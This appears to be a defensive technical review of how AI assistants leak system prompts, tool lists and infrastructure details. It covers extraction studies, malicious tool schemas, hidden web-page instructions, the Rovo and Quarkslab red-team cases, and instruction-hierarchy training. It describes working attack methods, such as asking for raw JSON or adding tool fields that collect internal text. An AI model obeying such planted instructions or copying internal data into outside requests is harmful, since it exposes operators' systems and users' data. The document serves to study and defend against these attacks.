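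The researchers also ran their agent on five production assistants and reported a mean similarity of 0.703 to the true prompts. Google's Gemini CLI scored highest (0.872), followed by Perplexity Sonar (0.680), OpenAI's Codex CLI (0.671), Copilot CLI (0.669) and Cursor (0.621). Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are open source, so anyone can read their prompts in the code. The paper gives no source for the true prompts of the other three, which makes their scores harder to trust.

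Even a reliable similarity score is weak evidence of whether an answer disclosed a particular detail. An answer can match most of a long prompt but omit the line that names an environment, or paraphrase the prompt badly and still include an environment name such as `prod-eu`.

### What a confidentiality instruction achieves

In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues themselves supplied the system prompts and measured how closely each model's answers matched them, so a lower score means better protection. They tested four models under three conditions: no defence, one sentence telling the model not to share its configuration, and a warning of about 2,500 characters that described the known ways of extracting a prompt.

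| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Mean | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction lowered the mean by 6.0% and the detailed warning lowered it by 18.4%. Claude's score rose slightly with the plain instruction, but the rise was small enough to be chance.

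The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because the researchers based the prompts on what the same models had said about themselves in the earlier experiment. A model could match such a prompt fairly well just by describing itself again. All three conditions included the prompt, so the test doesn't show what a model would score without one. The mean of 0.587 could reflect a serious leak or mostly generic self-description.

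The form of a confidentiality instruction also affects leakage. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* reports that rewriting an informal request as explicit rules cut leakage substantially in proprietary models, but less in LLaMA-3-8B, an open-weight model. This suggests that a model's training limits how well such rules work.

In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) avoided the problem of the missing prompt by placing a random 16-character code in the system prompt, with an emphatic instruction never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to get the code from 363 models on OpenRouter. A model failed if it reproduced the code exactly, even once.

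The agent obtained the code from 296 models, and 17 others were unavailable or could not take part in a text conversation. The remaining 50 never disclosed it, including some of the most capable recent models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Late in the experiment, when few models were left, roughly 2,700 further conversations produced only one more success, so the models that never disclosed the code had been tested heavily.

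Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5 did not reveal the code, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did, and GPT-5.5 again did not. Serpa and colleagues note that a model that did not reveal the code may still be vulnerable to untested methods.

A model that protects a random code may be less careful with a tool name. The instruction in this test identified the secret exactly, and the model never needed the code to help anyone. Larkway's assistant has to use `track_parcel` regularly, and with only a general rule about internal systems, it must decide what counts as internal. The test also did not check for paraphrases. That makes little difference for a random code, but a reply can reveal that claims are in a relational database without using the word PostgreSQL.

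### Training models to rank instructions

Providers try to make such rules more dependable by training models to rank instructions by who wrote them. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's order, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, tool. "System" here means the provider's own message, so Larkway's system prompt is at the developer level, above customers' messages and tool results.

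The ranking can be expressed in terms of sets of replies. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and go through the levels in order. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose Larkway's developer forbids any mention of internal hostnames. A customer who asks for an answer in French gets one, because the model can reply in French without mentioning a hostname. If she asks for the name of the claims server, no reply can satisfy both her and the developer, so the model should disregard her request.

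However, if the developer never wrote a rule about hostnames, her request conflicts with no instruction, and a model that follows the ranking perfectly may answer it. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) states the same condition, counting prompt extraction as a failure of the ranking when it leads to behaviour that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. The training by itself therefore protects only the parts of the context that the developer has declared confidential.

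Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks in which a high-ranking instruction conflicted with a lower-ranking one. In one type of task, the model had to protect a PIN. A second model wrote the conflicting message, tested it on GPT-5 Mini and revised it to make it harder to resist. A short program checked each reply and rewarded GPT-5 Mini if it had obeyed the higher-ranking instruction.

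A model could earn most of those rewards by refusing everything that mentions a password. The training set therefore includes tasks in which the information is not confidential and a refusal counts as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. A model trained without them would be more likely to refuse when the shop owner asks whether Larkway's systems work with her label software.

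With the full training set, average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. Against the original model, only 1.5% of attempts succeeded, but the testers made about 33 attempts per task and succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks. After training, they succeeded on 11.7%, even though they made about 52 attempts per task. Adding a second model that checked each reply lowered the task success rate to 7.1%.

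The training lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat from 71% to 66%, and also lowered a measure of how much users like its style. When the researchers trained an attacker specifically against the finished model, the attacker's success rate kept rising as its training continued.

Some of the ranking also comes from ordinary training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that models in recorded conversations nearly always obey the system prompt, so a model trained on those conversations learns to obey it too.

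Early versions were weak. In July 2024, Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's conclusion that system instructions were "still not a security boundary". Results have since improved substantially. OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and in August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports 99.99% robustness against users' attempts to override system or developer instructions. Robustness against malicious instructions in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

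The results for direct attacks agree with the test by Serpa and colleagues, in which both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra kept the code secret. But OpenAI's results combine many kinds of instruction, with no separate figure for keeping a system prompt or a tool list confidential. As TechRepublic notes, the rates also come from OpenAI's own test environments and do not give the probability of a breach in a real product. Larkway would need to test its own rule with its own tools in the context, and include in the test questions that customers have good reason to ask.

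## Disclosure through third-party tools and untrusted content

A customer who questions Larkway's assistant sees only its replies. But the model also writes arguments for tool calls, and the runtime passes these to whichever service runs the tool. If another company runs that service, any architecture details in the arguments leave Larkway without appearing in the chat.

### From context to tool argument

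Suppose Larkway adds a fourth tool, an address checker that another company offers through MCP. Its schema requires an address and a free-text field for background that might help with an unclear address. A customer whose claim has just failed asks Larkway to send her next parcel to a new flat. The model copies the address from her message, but it also has to fill in the background field. It might summarise the conversation, including the error message that contains `claims-db-02.larkway.internal`. The runtime sends both values to the address company's server, which can store them. The customer sees an ordinary reply confirming the address.

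Nobody attacked Larkway in this example, but a malicious service can deliberately use the same flow by offering a tool with a field for internal text, such as the assistant's instructions. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* that models often copy such text into an argument even when they refuse to state it in chat. They attribute this to providers having trained models to refuse explicit requests for their instructions, whereas a parameter in a schema looks like a blank in a form. This resembles the uneven refusal training that Zheng and colleagues described.

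Models also fill in fields that a tool plainly does not need. For *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered working tools, such as one that looks up medical articles, so that their schemas also included a field for the language model's name. Across ten models, the assistant supplied a name in 76.5% of cases on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate (36.25%), while GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest (98.75%). When the assistant could also choose the original tool, the average fell to 42.5%, but GPT-5's rate was still 86.25%.

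GPT-5 was much better at resisting instructions. When a tool result contained commands that pretended to come from the user, it obeyed them in only 0.33% of cases. A model can therefore usually resist commands in a tool's results and still give the tool whatever information its schema specifies. The benchmark is weaker evidence about hidden text, because a model's name is a minor detail that the model may have learned or guessed from training.

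### Six coding agents

Xie and colleagues tested whether tool arguments can carry much longer internal text in six coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. The vendor of a coding agent gives every customer the same built-in instructions, so the researchers didn't need a victim. They could install each agent themselves, connect their own tool and read what it received. The recovered text described the vendor's design, including the agent's role, the schemas of its built-in tools and its safety rules.

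In the first experiment, the researchers simulated the agents. Most of the vendors keep their system prompts private, so they used versions from a public collection of leaked prompts. They gave each prompt to five models and compared the text that reached the tool with the original. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity in meaning ranged from 0.891 for Claude Code to 0.958 for Cline. The best score for any method that asked for the prompt in chat was 0.691.

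The chat methods recovered less than that score suggests. Their outputs were often refusals or paraphrased fragments, yet still typically scored between 0.5 and 0.7. The tool arguments consistently contained recognisable parts of the prompts, but they were not exact copies. They scored between 0.375 and 0.647 on a measure of differences in wording, where 0 means identical.

The second experiment used the real products, in 25 combinations of agent and model. The researchers took each method's best attempt out of ten and measured what share it contained of the sentences recovered by all the methods together, a score called pseudo-recall. The tool-argument method had the best result in 18 combinations. In five others no method recovered anything, and four of those five used GPT-5.

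The two remaining combinations used Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Copilot, the tool-argument method scored 0.13, while a chat-based method scored 0.87. In Cursor, the scores were 0 and 0.78. Xie and colleagues suggest that Gemini filters tool arguments more strictly than chat replies. This fits their results for Cline and Windsurf, where the tool-argument method worked with Gemini. Those agents' system prompts contain the tool schemas as ordinary text, so a tool call may not pass through the channel that Gemini filters. If a provider protects only one channel, the same text can still leak through the other.

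### What the newer releases show

These leak results are for 2025 releases, with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Xie and colleagues revised the paper in June 2026, they added newer releases of five agents but tested them only for hijacking, in which a malicious tool makes the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They could not include Copilot because GitHub had suspended new individual subscriptions. The table shows the percentage of hijacking attempts that succeeded, with up to ten per combination.

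| Agent, newer release | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested | None |
| Cursor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | Composer 2: 0% |
| Trae | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 100% | None |
| Windsurf | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% | None |
| Cline | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% | Grok-4.20: 100% |

Part of the improvement comes from changes to the agents. Cursor and Claude Code now show the model only the names of outside tools at first, not their full descriptions. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hijacking rate fell from 100% to 20% between the old and new releases of Cursor, and from 70% to 0% in Claude Code. In Windsurf, which had no comparable redesign, the rate rose from 90% to 100%.

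Xie and colleagues call this redesign the decisive defence, but judging by their figures, the choice of model seems to matter about as much. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 resisted every attempt in Cline and Windsurf too, and those agents did not have the redesign.

It is less clear whether either change prevents leaks through tool arguments. A model has to see a tool's parameters before it can write a valid call, so it can still encounter a field meant to collect internal text. It can also fill in that field without seeing a suspicious command to refuse. GPT-5's results in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues show how much the two kinds of resistance can differ.

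### Five conditions for a leak

According to Xie and colleagues, this kind of leak requires five conditions to hold at once. A developer can therefore stop it by removing any one of them. The table applies the conditions to Larkway's address checker.

| Condition | How Larkway meets it | What would break the flow |
|---|---|---|
| The internal text is in the context when the model writes the argument | The claims error contained a hostname | An error message without the hostname |
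| An outsider controls a connected tool and its description | The address company writes the schema | A schema that Larkway writes itself, or vetting before connection |
| A required field can hold useful text | The background field accepts any text | A fixed list of options, or no background field |
| The outsider can read the argument | The call goes to the address company's server | A copy of the checker that runs inside Larkway's network |
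| Nothing reliably removes internal text before the call | The runtime forwards arguments unchanged | A check on arguments in the runtime |

Larkway can take the hostname out of its error messages, but it has to leave the tool names in the context. Restricting what each field accepts is often practical, since a field that accepts only a valid postcode can't hold a hostname. An address field has to accept more varied text, so a model could write other information into it.

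An outsider may be able to read a tool call's arguments without operating the tool. For example, if senders could read the claims customers file for their parcels, a hostname that the model writes into the text of an `open_claim` call would reach the sender, even though the call never leaves Larkway's systems.

### Lists of installed tools

An attacker can study a coding agent's built-in instructions on their own computer, but the tools that other people have added differ from user to user. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a malicious tool could obtain a user's list of tools. The model has to select the malicious tool and include the list in its arguments, and the tool's code then has to send the list to the attacker. Forwarding received data is ordinary programming, so the paper concentrates on the first two steps.

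They simulated 200 users with requests in ten areas, including email, medicine and travel. Each user had several legitimate tools and the malicious one. An assistant running on Qwen-3-8B, a small open-weight model, selected the malicious tool in 86% of cases. When it did, 76% of the tool names it passed on belonged to that user (precision 0.76), and the argument contained 65% of the user's tools on average (recall 0.65). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.68.

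Precision and recall leave out the cases in which the model chose a different tool. With those cases included, the malicious tool obtained about 56% of the tool names (0.86 × 0.65). The last column of the table gives this product for each model that Jia and colleagues tested. They developed the malicious tools against Qwen-3-8B and tried them unchanged on the other models.

| Model | Malicious tool selected | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tool names obtained overall |
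|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 86% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60% | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 44% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 60% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 47% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 70% | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85% | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 71% |

The other models mostly selected the malicious tool less often, but the lists they passed to it were more complete and accurate. Jia and colleagues suggest that models which are better at using tools also follow more of the instructions in a tool's description. GPT-5.1 disclosed the largest share overall. File permissions would not have prevented the disclosure, because the model wrote the list into the argument and the tool never had to open a file.

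The simulations probably overstate the risk in a finished product. The attack succeeded less often when users had more legitimate tools, because the model had more alternatives to the malicious one. In a separate test on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where each trial offered 20 tools, the model selected the malicious tool in 22 of 100 trials. The malicious tools in this test tried to obtain the conversation history, so the test doesn't measure how often such attacks obtain tool lists. When the model selected one, the text it passed on was close to the original, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical.

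The same model in Claude Code resisted every hijacking attempt by Xie and colleagues. The two studies used different tests, so their rates are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that a model that refuses to run commands from an untrusted source may still fill in a form supplied by one.

Jia and colleagues tested four injection detectors, including Meta's first Prompt Guard and a scanner built for MCP. The detectors missed 98% to 100% of the tools designed to obtain tool lists. Such detectors mainly look for explicit commands to ignore instructions or steal data, but the tools' descriptions were plausible and contained no such commands. Xie and colleagues found that Prompt Guard 2 also classified the description of their leaking tool as harmless.

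### Instructions in web pages

An attacker who can't persuade anyone to install a tool may be able to use one the assistant already has. Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any link in a conversation, and the runtime adds the page's title, description and text to the context. Instructions hidden in the page can then lead the model to request a URL on the attacker's server that includes information from the context. The attacker can read that information in the server's log.

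In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured this with an assistant built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model they ran locally. The user's message always asked for a summary of a page. The researchers put instructions in the page's title, metadata, body or link text. They also compared direct links with redirects, and a single outgoing request with several requests that each carried a piece of the data. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

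In 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), the assistant sent at least one request to the researchers' collecting server. It sent none in 120 control runs with clean pages, so the planted instructions almost certainly caused the requests. The leaked data was in the requests, and the assistant's final reply looked harmless in 95% of the 423 runs, so a harm classifier or sensitive-data filter that checked only the reply would have missed nearly all the leaks.

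A request does not always contain the secret. When the instructions called for a single request, the assistant sent one in 99% of runs, and in 96.7% of runs the first request contained sensitive data. When they called for splitting the data across several requests, it sent requests in 77% of runs, but the first one contained sensitive data in only 26.3%. The paper gives a lower figure, 15.8%, for the first three requests together. By the paper's own definition, this figure can't be lower than the figure for the first request alone, so the results for split data are unreliable.

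Lan and colleagues deliberately made conditions easy for the attacker by placing the sensitive data directly in the context, using a minimal system prompt and leaving the page text uncleaned. They argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. However, OpenAI reports high robustness for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests the opposite. The 88.1% rate shows that the route works, but it is a poor estimate of the rate for a current commercial assistant.

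The secret in these tests was user data, such as an API key, but a web address can carry a tool name just as easily.

In a smaller comparison, with 30 runs for each defence, Lan and colleagues added a rule to the system prompt against following instructions from web content. The assistant still sent data in 66.7% of runs. Labelling the web text as untrusted had no effect on its own. When the runtime allowed requests only to approved domains, the model attempted the forbidden request in every run and the runtime always blocked it. The attacker's domain in this test was not on the approved list, so the result does not cover an attacker who can receive data through an approved site.

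### The Atlassian Rovo case

In *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* (August 2026), the security company PromptArmor documented the same flow in a commercial product. Rovo is an AI assistant that works across Atlassian's software, including Jira, which companies use to track tasks and faults, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. PromptArmor showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Rovo send the contents of both to an outside website.

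In the demonstration, a user uploaded the file and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, added what it found to a web address and opened that address with its page-retrieval tool. It did not ask for separate approval. A user who returned to the chat later would have seen suggestions for the tickets and no trace of the transfer. The attack worked even with Rovo's web search switched off, because that setting did not remove the page-retrieval tool.

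PromptArmor demonstrated the theft of tickets and documents, and did not report trying to obtain Rovo's tool list. But several parts of such a leak would also contain architecture details, most obviously the tickets and documents themselves. Engineering teams use Jira and Confluence to report faults and describe their systems, so the stolen text could easily include hostnames, environment names and database types. If Larkway kept its fault reports in Jira, a ticket about the failed claim would probably include the error message with the claims server's name. Stolen tickets and documents could therefore expose many more systems than the assistant itself uses.

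Rovo can also read from other companies' products through connectors, so an Outlook email in the attacker's log would show that the company had linked Outlook to Rovo. A request that arrives while web search is off also shows the attacker that the assistant can still open web pages. If Rovo's tool schemas are in the context when it writes the address, as they are in the systems described earlier, the attacker could use planted instructions to request them in the same way as a ticket.

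The Hacker News (2026) reported a separate flaw in Rovo that Varonis, another security company, had found. A specially prepared link could load an attacker's instructions into the chat when a signed-in user clicked it. In a demonstration, this exposed a private API key stored in Confluence, which shows that such documents can contain credentials as well as descriptions of systems. Atlassian fixed the link flaw on 8 July 2026.

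PromptArmor had reported its own finding to Atlassian on 23 May and wrote on 5 August that Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News could not confirm a fix as of 8 August. It also questioned PromptArmor's description of the attack as "zero-click", because the user has to give Rovo the file and make a request. Neither security company reported that anyone had used these methods against a real organisation. Both attacks could reach only what the signed-in user had permission to see, so an engineer's account would probably expose far more architecture details than a salesperson's.

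## Disclosure through the application's own output

Larkway's software can also send architecture details straight to the customer. Sometimes the model copies them into its reply from a tool result or an error message, and the runtime passes the text on unchanged. The runtime can also send them alongside the reply, in data that reaches the customer's browser but that the chat window does not display.

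### Data the chat window does not display

Suppose Larkway gives its assistant a tool for searching the company's guide to prohibited goods. A customer asks whether she can send a camping stove, and the assistant looks it up. The chat window needs only the reply, but the runtime sends the browser its whole record of the request, because the developer found that convenient during testing. Anyone can read this record with the browser's developer tools.

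| Data in the record | Example | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | The stove can go, but not its gas canister | Nothing about the architecture |
| Tool call | `search_goods_guide`, with the search text | A tool name and its parameters |
| Document metadata | A file name, an internal identifier and a search score | How Larkway stores and searches its documents |
| Framework identifier | A run number with a recognisable prefix | The software library behind the assistant |

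This mistake occurs in real products. The ACTION AI Institute, a US research centre for AI and cybersecurity, examined 20 chatbot plugins, which are ready-made assistants that website owners install. Three plugins, on more than 500 websites, exposed the system prompt in requests from the visitor's browser. Three plugins, on more than 250 university websites, exposed, word for word, documents from the site's administrators.

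Madrid-García and Rujas (2026), in *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, documented a more serious case in a public chatbot for patients. The chatbot generally deflected their requests for its system prompt. But whenever a visitor asked a question, their browser sent a request containing the prompt, the search settings, and details of seven language-model services, one active and six on standby. Without logging in, the researchers also obtained a machine-readable description of 25 API endpoints and the internal hostname of the document database. They could reconstruct all eight documents the chatbot searched and read the 1,000 most recent conversations. The developers took the chatbot offline after the researchers reported this in April 2026.

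*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats prompt leakage and older configuration leaks, such as those from misconfigured APIs, as the same basic problem, because both expose settings that should be secret. But they need different repairs. A better-trained model would not have prevented the medical chatbot's leak, which did not depend on anything the model wrote.

### The Quarkslab case

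The security company Quarkslab found nearly the reverse in a customer's support assistant, which protected its system prompt but disclosed much of the rest of its design. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes the red-team exercise, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses. Quarkslab attacked the assistant in the customer's pre-production environment, used for testing software before release, and did not know which model it used. Because a model's replies vary, the team sent series of prompts with an automated tool, PyRIT, then repeated the promising ones by hand in fresh sessions until they worked reliably.

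The team made more than 200 attempts, and the first 129 failed. All of them tried to make the assistant say something about itself. Some asked directly, while others hid the question inside a legitimate request, imitated debugging records or planted false tool results.

The team then tried specifying the form of the answer, asking for raw structured data rather than prose. It requested the data in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange information. The first such attempt also failed, but attempt 131 produced a leak.

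By the end of the exercise, the assistant had disclosed its router (the component that directs each request to a suitable agent), the agents behind it, its tools and the arguments of its tool calls. It had also returned its safety classifier's output and internal procedures for support staff, including the documents' metadata, but it never disclosed its system prompt. Once the team knew that the format change worked, it needed only a small script to collect the procedures subject by subject.

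El Yadini explains the leak by saying that a rule in the system prompt "reads the question, not the answer". This fits what the assistant did, although the rule actually stays in the context while the model writes its reply. A rule against discussing the assistant does not clearly cover a question about a claim, whatever format the customer asks for. When answering in prose, the model would normally pick out the facts that answer the question, but when returning raw data, it can also copy everything else in the tool result.

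The 129 failures are weak evidence about requests of a different kind. If they had been independent attempts with the same chance of success, that chance would probably have been below 2.3%, since a higher chance would have produced at least one success at least 95% of the time. A developer who tested only questions about the assistant could have calculated that figure and still missed the leak.

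The assistant's answers also carried identifiers beginning with `lc_run--`, so the team could tell that it used LangChain, an open-source framework for building applications on language models. An outsider who knows the framework can look up its published flaws. For example, the security company Cyata described a LangChain flaw involving metadata fields that a model's output can influence. LangChain's developers fixed it in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81. The prefix doesn't include a version number, so an outsider can't tell from it whether a particular assistant still has the flaw.

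### What the laboratory copy adds

Quarkslab could not publish its customer's data, so it used Claude Code to build a copy of the system for the demonstrations in the article. The copy is a support assistant for a fictional health insurer, with a router, five agents, four tools, a safety classifier and four invented internal procedures. These numbers describe only the copy, and the customer's system was more complex. The copy runs on GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, and has a protective rule in its system prompt. Its web endpoint returns whatever the model writes.

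In one demonstration, the assistant answers a question about a claim in normal prose, then answers the same question with the tool's full output as raw JSON. This makes the mechanism easy to see, but Quarkslab designed the weak endpoint itself, and El Yadini cautions that this copy of the real exercise does not reproduce its success rates. The demonstration can't show how many commercial assistants would fail this way, or whether a newer model would.

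The real exercise is better evidence than the laboratory test that a company can build an assistant with this weakness. However, the disclosed details are harder to verify, and a model that has to produce structured data may invent plausible fields. Quarkslab can check the laboratory assistant's replies against the configuration it wrote, but checking the real assistant's replies requires the customer's records, which readers don't have.

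Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) reports a similar result with no change of format. A client had left a development version of a chatbot open to the internet. For an hour the chatbot resisted every attempt at prompt injection, including requests for its system prompt. But it readily explained that it wrote database queries and passed them to a group of agents, and supplied the queries and a full list of the tables those agents could read. When the tester asked for the contents of one table, the chatbot returned 100 rows of real customer data, which is good evidence that at least that table name was real. The client took the chatbot down the same day.

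### Error messages and debug pages

At Larkway, an error message from `open_claim` put the claims server's hostname into the context. OSV's *CVE-2026-82580* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes the same problem in ash_ai, an open-source library that lets language models use an application's tools. From version 0.6.0 until the fix in 1.0.0, ash_ai put the full text of tool errors into the conversation. That text could contain database messages and query fragments, and the model typically relayed it to the user. A user who could influence a tool's arguments could cause such an error on purpose.

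The library also sent the error text as a separate event during the conversation. An application that forwarded those events to the browser would have disclosed the text even if the model had left it out of its reply. Version 1.0.0 passes these errors through a formatter that the library already used for other tool errors.

An error page can disclose far more than a chat reply. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx examined a large enterprise's publicly accessible assistant. It was built on Django, a Python web framework, and its developers had left on debug mode, which shows a detailed page meant for developers when an error is unhandled. One malformed request, sent without logging in, returned a page with every API route, the system prompt and the administrator's username and password. The researchers didn't need to send the model any messages.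 The password let them read every conversation and change the assistant's configuration. The organisation has since fixed the problems.

Error messages can also reveal a system's design gradually. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security company CodeWall, describes how the company's automated agent broke into Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant, in February 2026. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 API endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of these inserted field names from incoming requests directly into database queries, and the resulting error messages repeated the names. Over fifteen attempts, the errors revealed more of the query's structure, until the agent could read live data. It also found 95 configurations for AI models, including system prompts.

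CodeWall sells this kind of testing, and the claims about how much it accessed rest largely on its own account. McKinsey closed the endpoints within a day of receiving the report. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) states that the breach compromised no client data. However much CodeWall accessed, the role of the error messages is plausible, because attackers have long used them this way against ordinary websites.

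### Is output filtering the only fix that holds?

El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is "the only fix that holds". The exercise does support using a filter over a rule in the system prompt. A filter runs outside the model and inspects the finished reply, so the customer's wording of the request does not matter. Larkway could block every reply that contains `open_claim`, in prose or in JSON. The filter would have to look for architecture details specifically, since harm classifiers have no category for them.

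But a filter that easily finds an exact tool name or hostname may miss an internal procedure that the model has reworded for a customer, if the new wording contains no fixed phrase to match. A filter that checked only the model's replies would also have missed the medical chatbot's browser traffic, the separate error events from ash_ai and the Django debug page.

Returning a fixed set of fields works better for data that accompanies the reply. Madrid-García and Rujas recommend sending the browser only the generated answer and safe citations. At Larkway, the runtime would copy those two fields from its record and drop the rest, including the tool call, the search score and the run number. It would not have to recognise any of them as sensitive. But restricting the fields alone would not have stopped the Quarkslab leak if the raw data was inside the answer, as it is in the laboratory copy.

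A stricter design limits the answer too, by letting the model choose only among prewritten sentences. The security company Praetorian tested an assistant with fixed chat replies, but the model could still fill in form fields on the page, which Praetorian identified as a possible way to extract the system prompt. Fixed fields are therefore reliable only if the runtime also restricts their values, for example by accepting only a date in a date field. Larkway could announce a new delivery day this way, but it could hardly explain a rejected claim without some free text.

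Keeping internal data out of the context protects it in every format, and is the obvious remedy for credentials. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a popular travel-planning application whose developer put the key for Amap, a mapping service, in the system prompt so the route-planning tool would work. Anyone who extracted the prompt also got the key. The tool would have worked just as well if the runtime had added the key to each call, as Larkway's runtime does.

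Some kinds of information in the Quarkslab case are easier than others for a developer to leave out, and some are easier for a filter to find in a free-text answer.

| Information | Can the developer keep it out of the context? | Can a filter recognise it in a reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Router and agent names | Often, if ordinary code does the routing | Yes, if the model uses the exact names |
| Tool names and arguments | No, the model needs them to write calls | Names yes, but argument values vary |
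| Safety-classifier output | Yes, the runtime can act on it alone | Yes in its original format, less reliably in prose |
| Document metadata | Mostly, though a citation may need a title | Yes for file names and identifiers |
| Internal procedures | Only the parts the assistant doesn't use | Exact copies yes, reworded passages with difficulty |

El Yadini's claim is therefore too broad. Keeping the classifier's output and most of the metadata out of the context is safer than trying to catch them in a reply. The claim holds better for tool names, because the model needs them and a fixed answer field can still contain them. Internal procedures are hard to protect with any of these measures, because the assistant may need them to handle a customer's claim correctly. Somebody at the company therefore has to decide which passages customers may see and store the rest where the assistant can't retrieve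 it.

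## How disclosure is measured and invented details are recognised

Suppose a tester asks Larkway's assistant which tools it has, and it lists `track_parcel`, `open_claim` and `cancel_delivery`. Larkway has no tool called `cancel_delivery`. The model invented the name, which is plausible because a delivery company might let customers cancel. The tester can't tell from the reply alone which names the model invented and which it copied from its context. The same is true of hostnames, because companies tend to name their servers in a few common ways. A model could easily write `claims-db.larkway.internal` for a server that does not exist.

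To tell the two apart, an assessor needs ground truth, meaning the actual text in the model's context when it replied.

### Sources of ground truth

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) wrote in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* that prompts extracted from commercial products generally cannot be verified, because most companies keep the real ones secret. Claude 3 was an exception, since a version of its system prompt was public. The published text dated from 4 March 2024, while the extracted text gave the current date as 13 March. A strict comparison would count the later date as an error, although it was probably correct.

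For open-source products such as Gemini CLI, disclosed text can also be checked against the source code. The code contains the exact wording of the built-in prompt, but not what the runtime adds during a conversation, such as a tool's error message.

Public collections of leaked prompts are weaker evidence, because other people extracted the prompts and they may include invented details. Xie and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their simulations because they knew exactly which leaked prompt each simulated agent had, even if it differed from the vendor's real prompt.

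The best ground truth comes from a test system that the assessor controls. Larkway could run a copy of its assistant and log the full context before every reply. The log would have to include error messages as well as the system prompt and tool schemas, because the claims server's hostname entered the context through an error message. An assessor without that message would mark a correct hostname as invented. Larkway could also rename `open_claim` in the test copy to something no model would guess. If the new name appears in a reply, the model must have taken it from the context.

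### Word overlap

Word overlap measures how many of the original words a recovered text contains, usually in the same order. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito used two versions. An exact match requires every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word in the recovered text. An approximate match requires

(length of the longest sequence of words common to both texts) / (length of the prompt) ≥ 0.9

where the words must be in the same order but need not be adjacent, and the paper counts tokens rather than whole words. The choice makes a large difference. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, on a set of 153 role descriptions, 14.4% of the extractions were exact matches and 76.5% were approximate ones. Neither version penalises additions, so a complete copy of a prompt with three invented tools at the end would still get full marks.

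Word overlap also gives every word the same weight. Suppose the error in Larkway's context reads "Claim not saved: no reply from the database server claims-db-02.larkway.internal", which is ten words counting the hostname as one. A reply that repeats the sentence with the wrong server number matches nine of the ten words and passes the 90% threshold, but a reply that gives only the correct hostname scores 10%.

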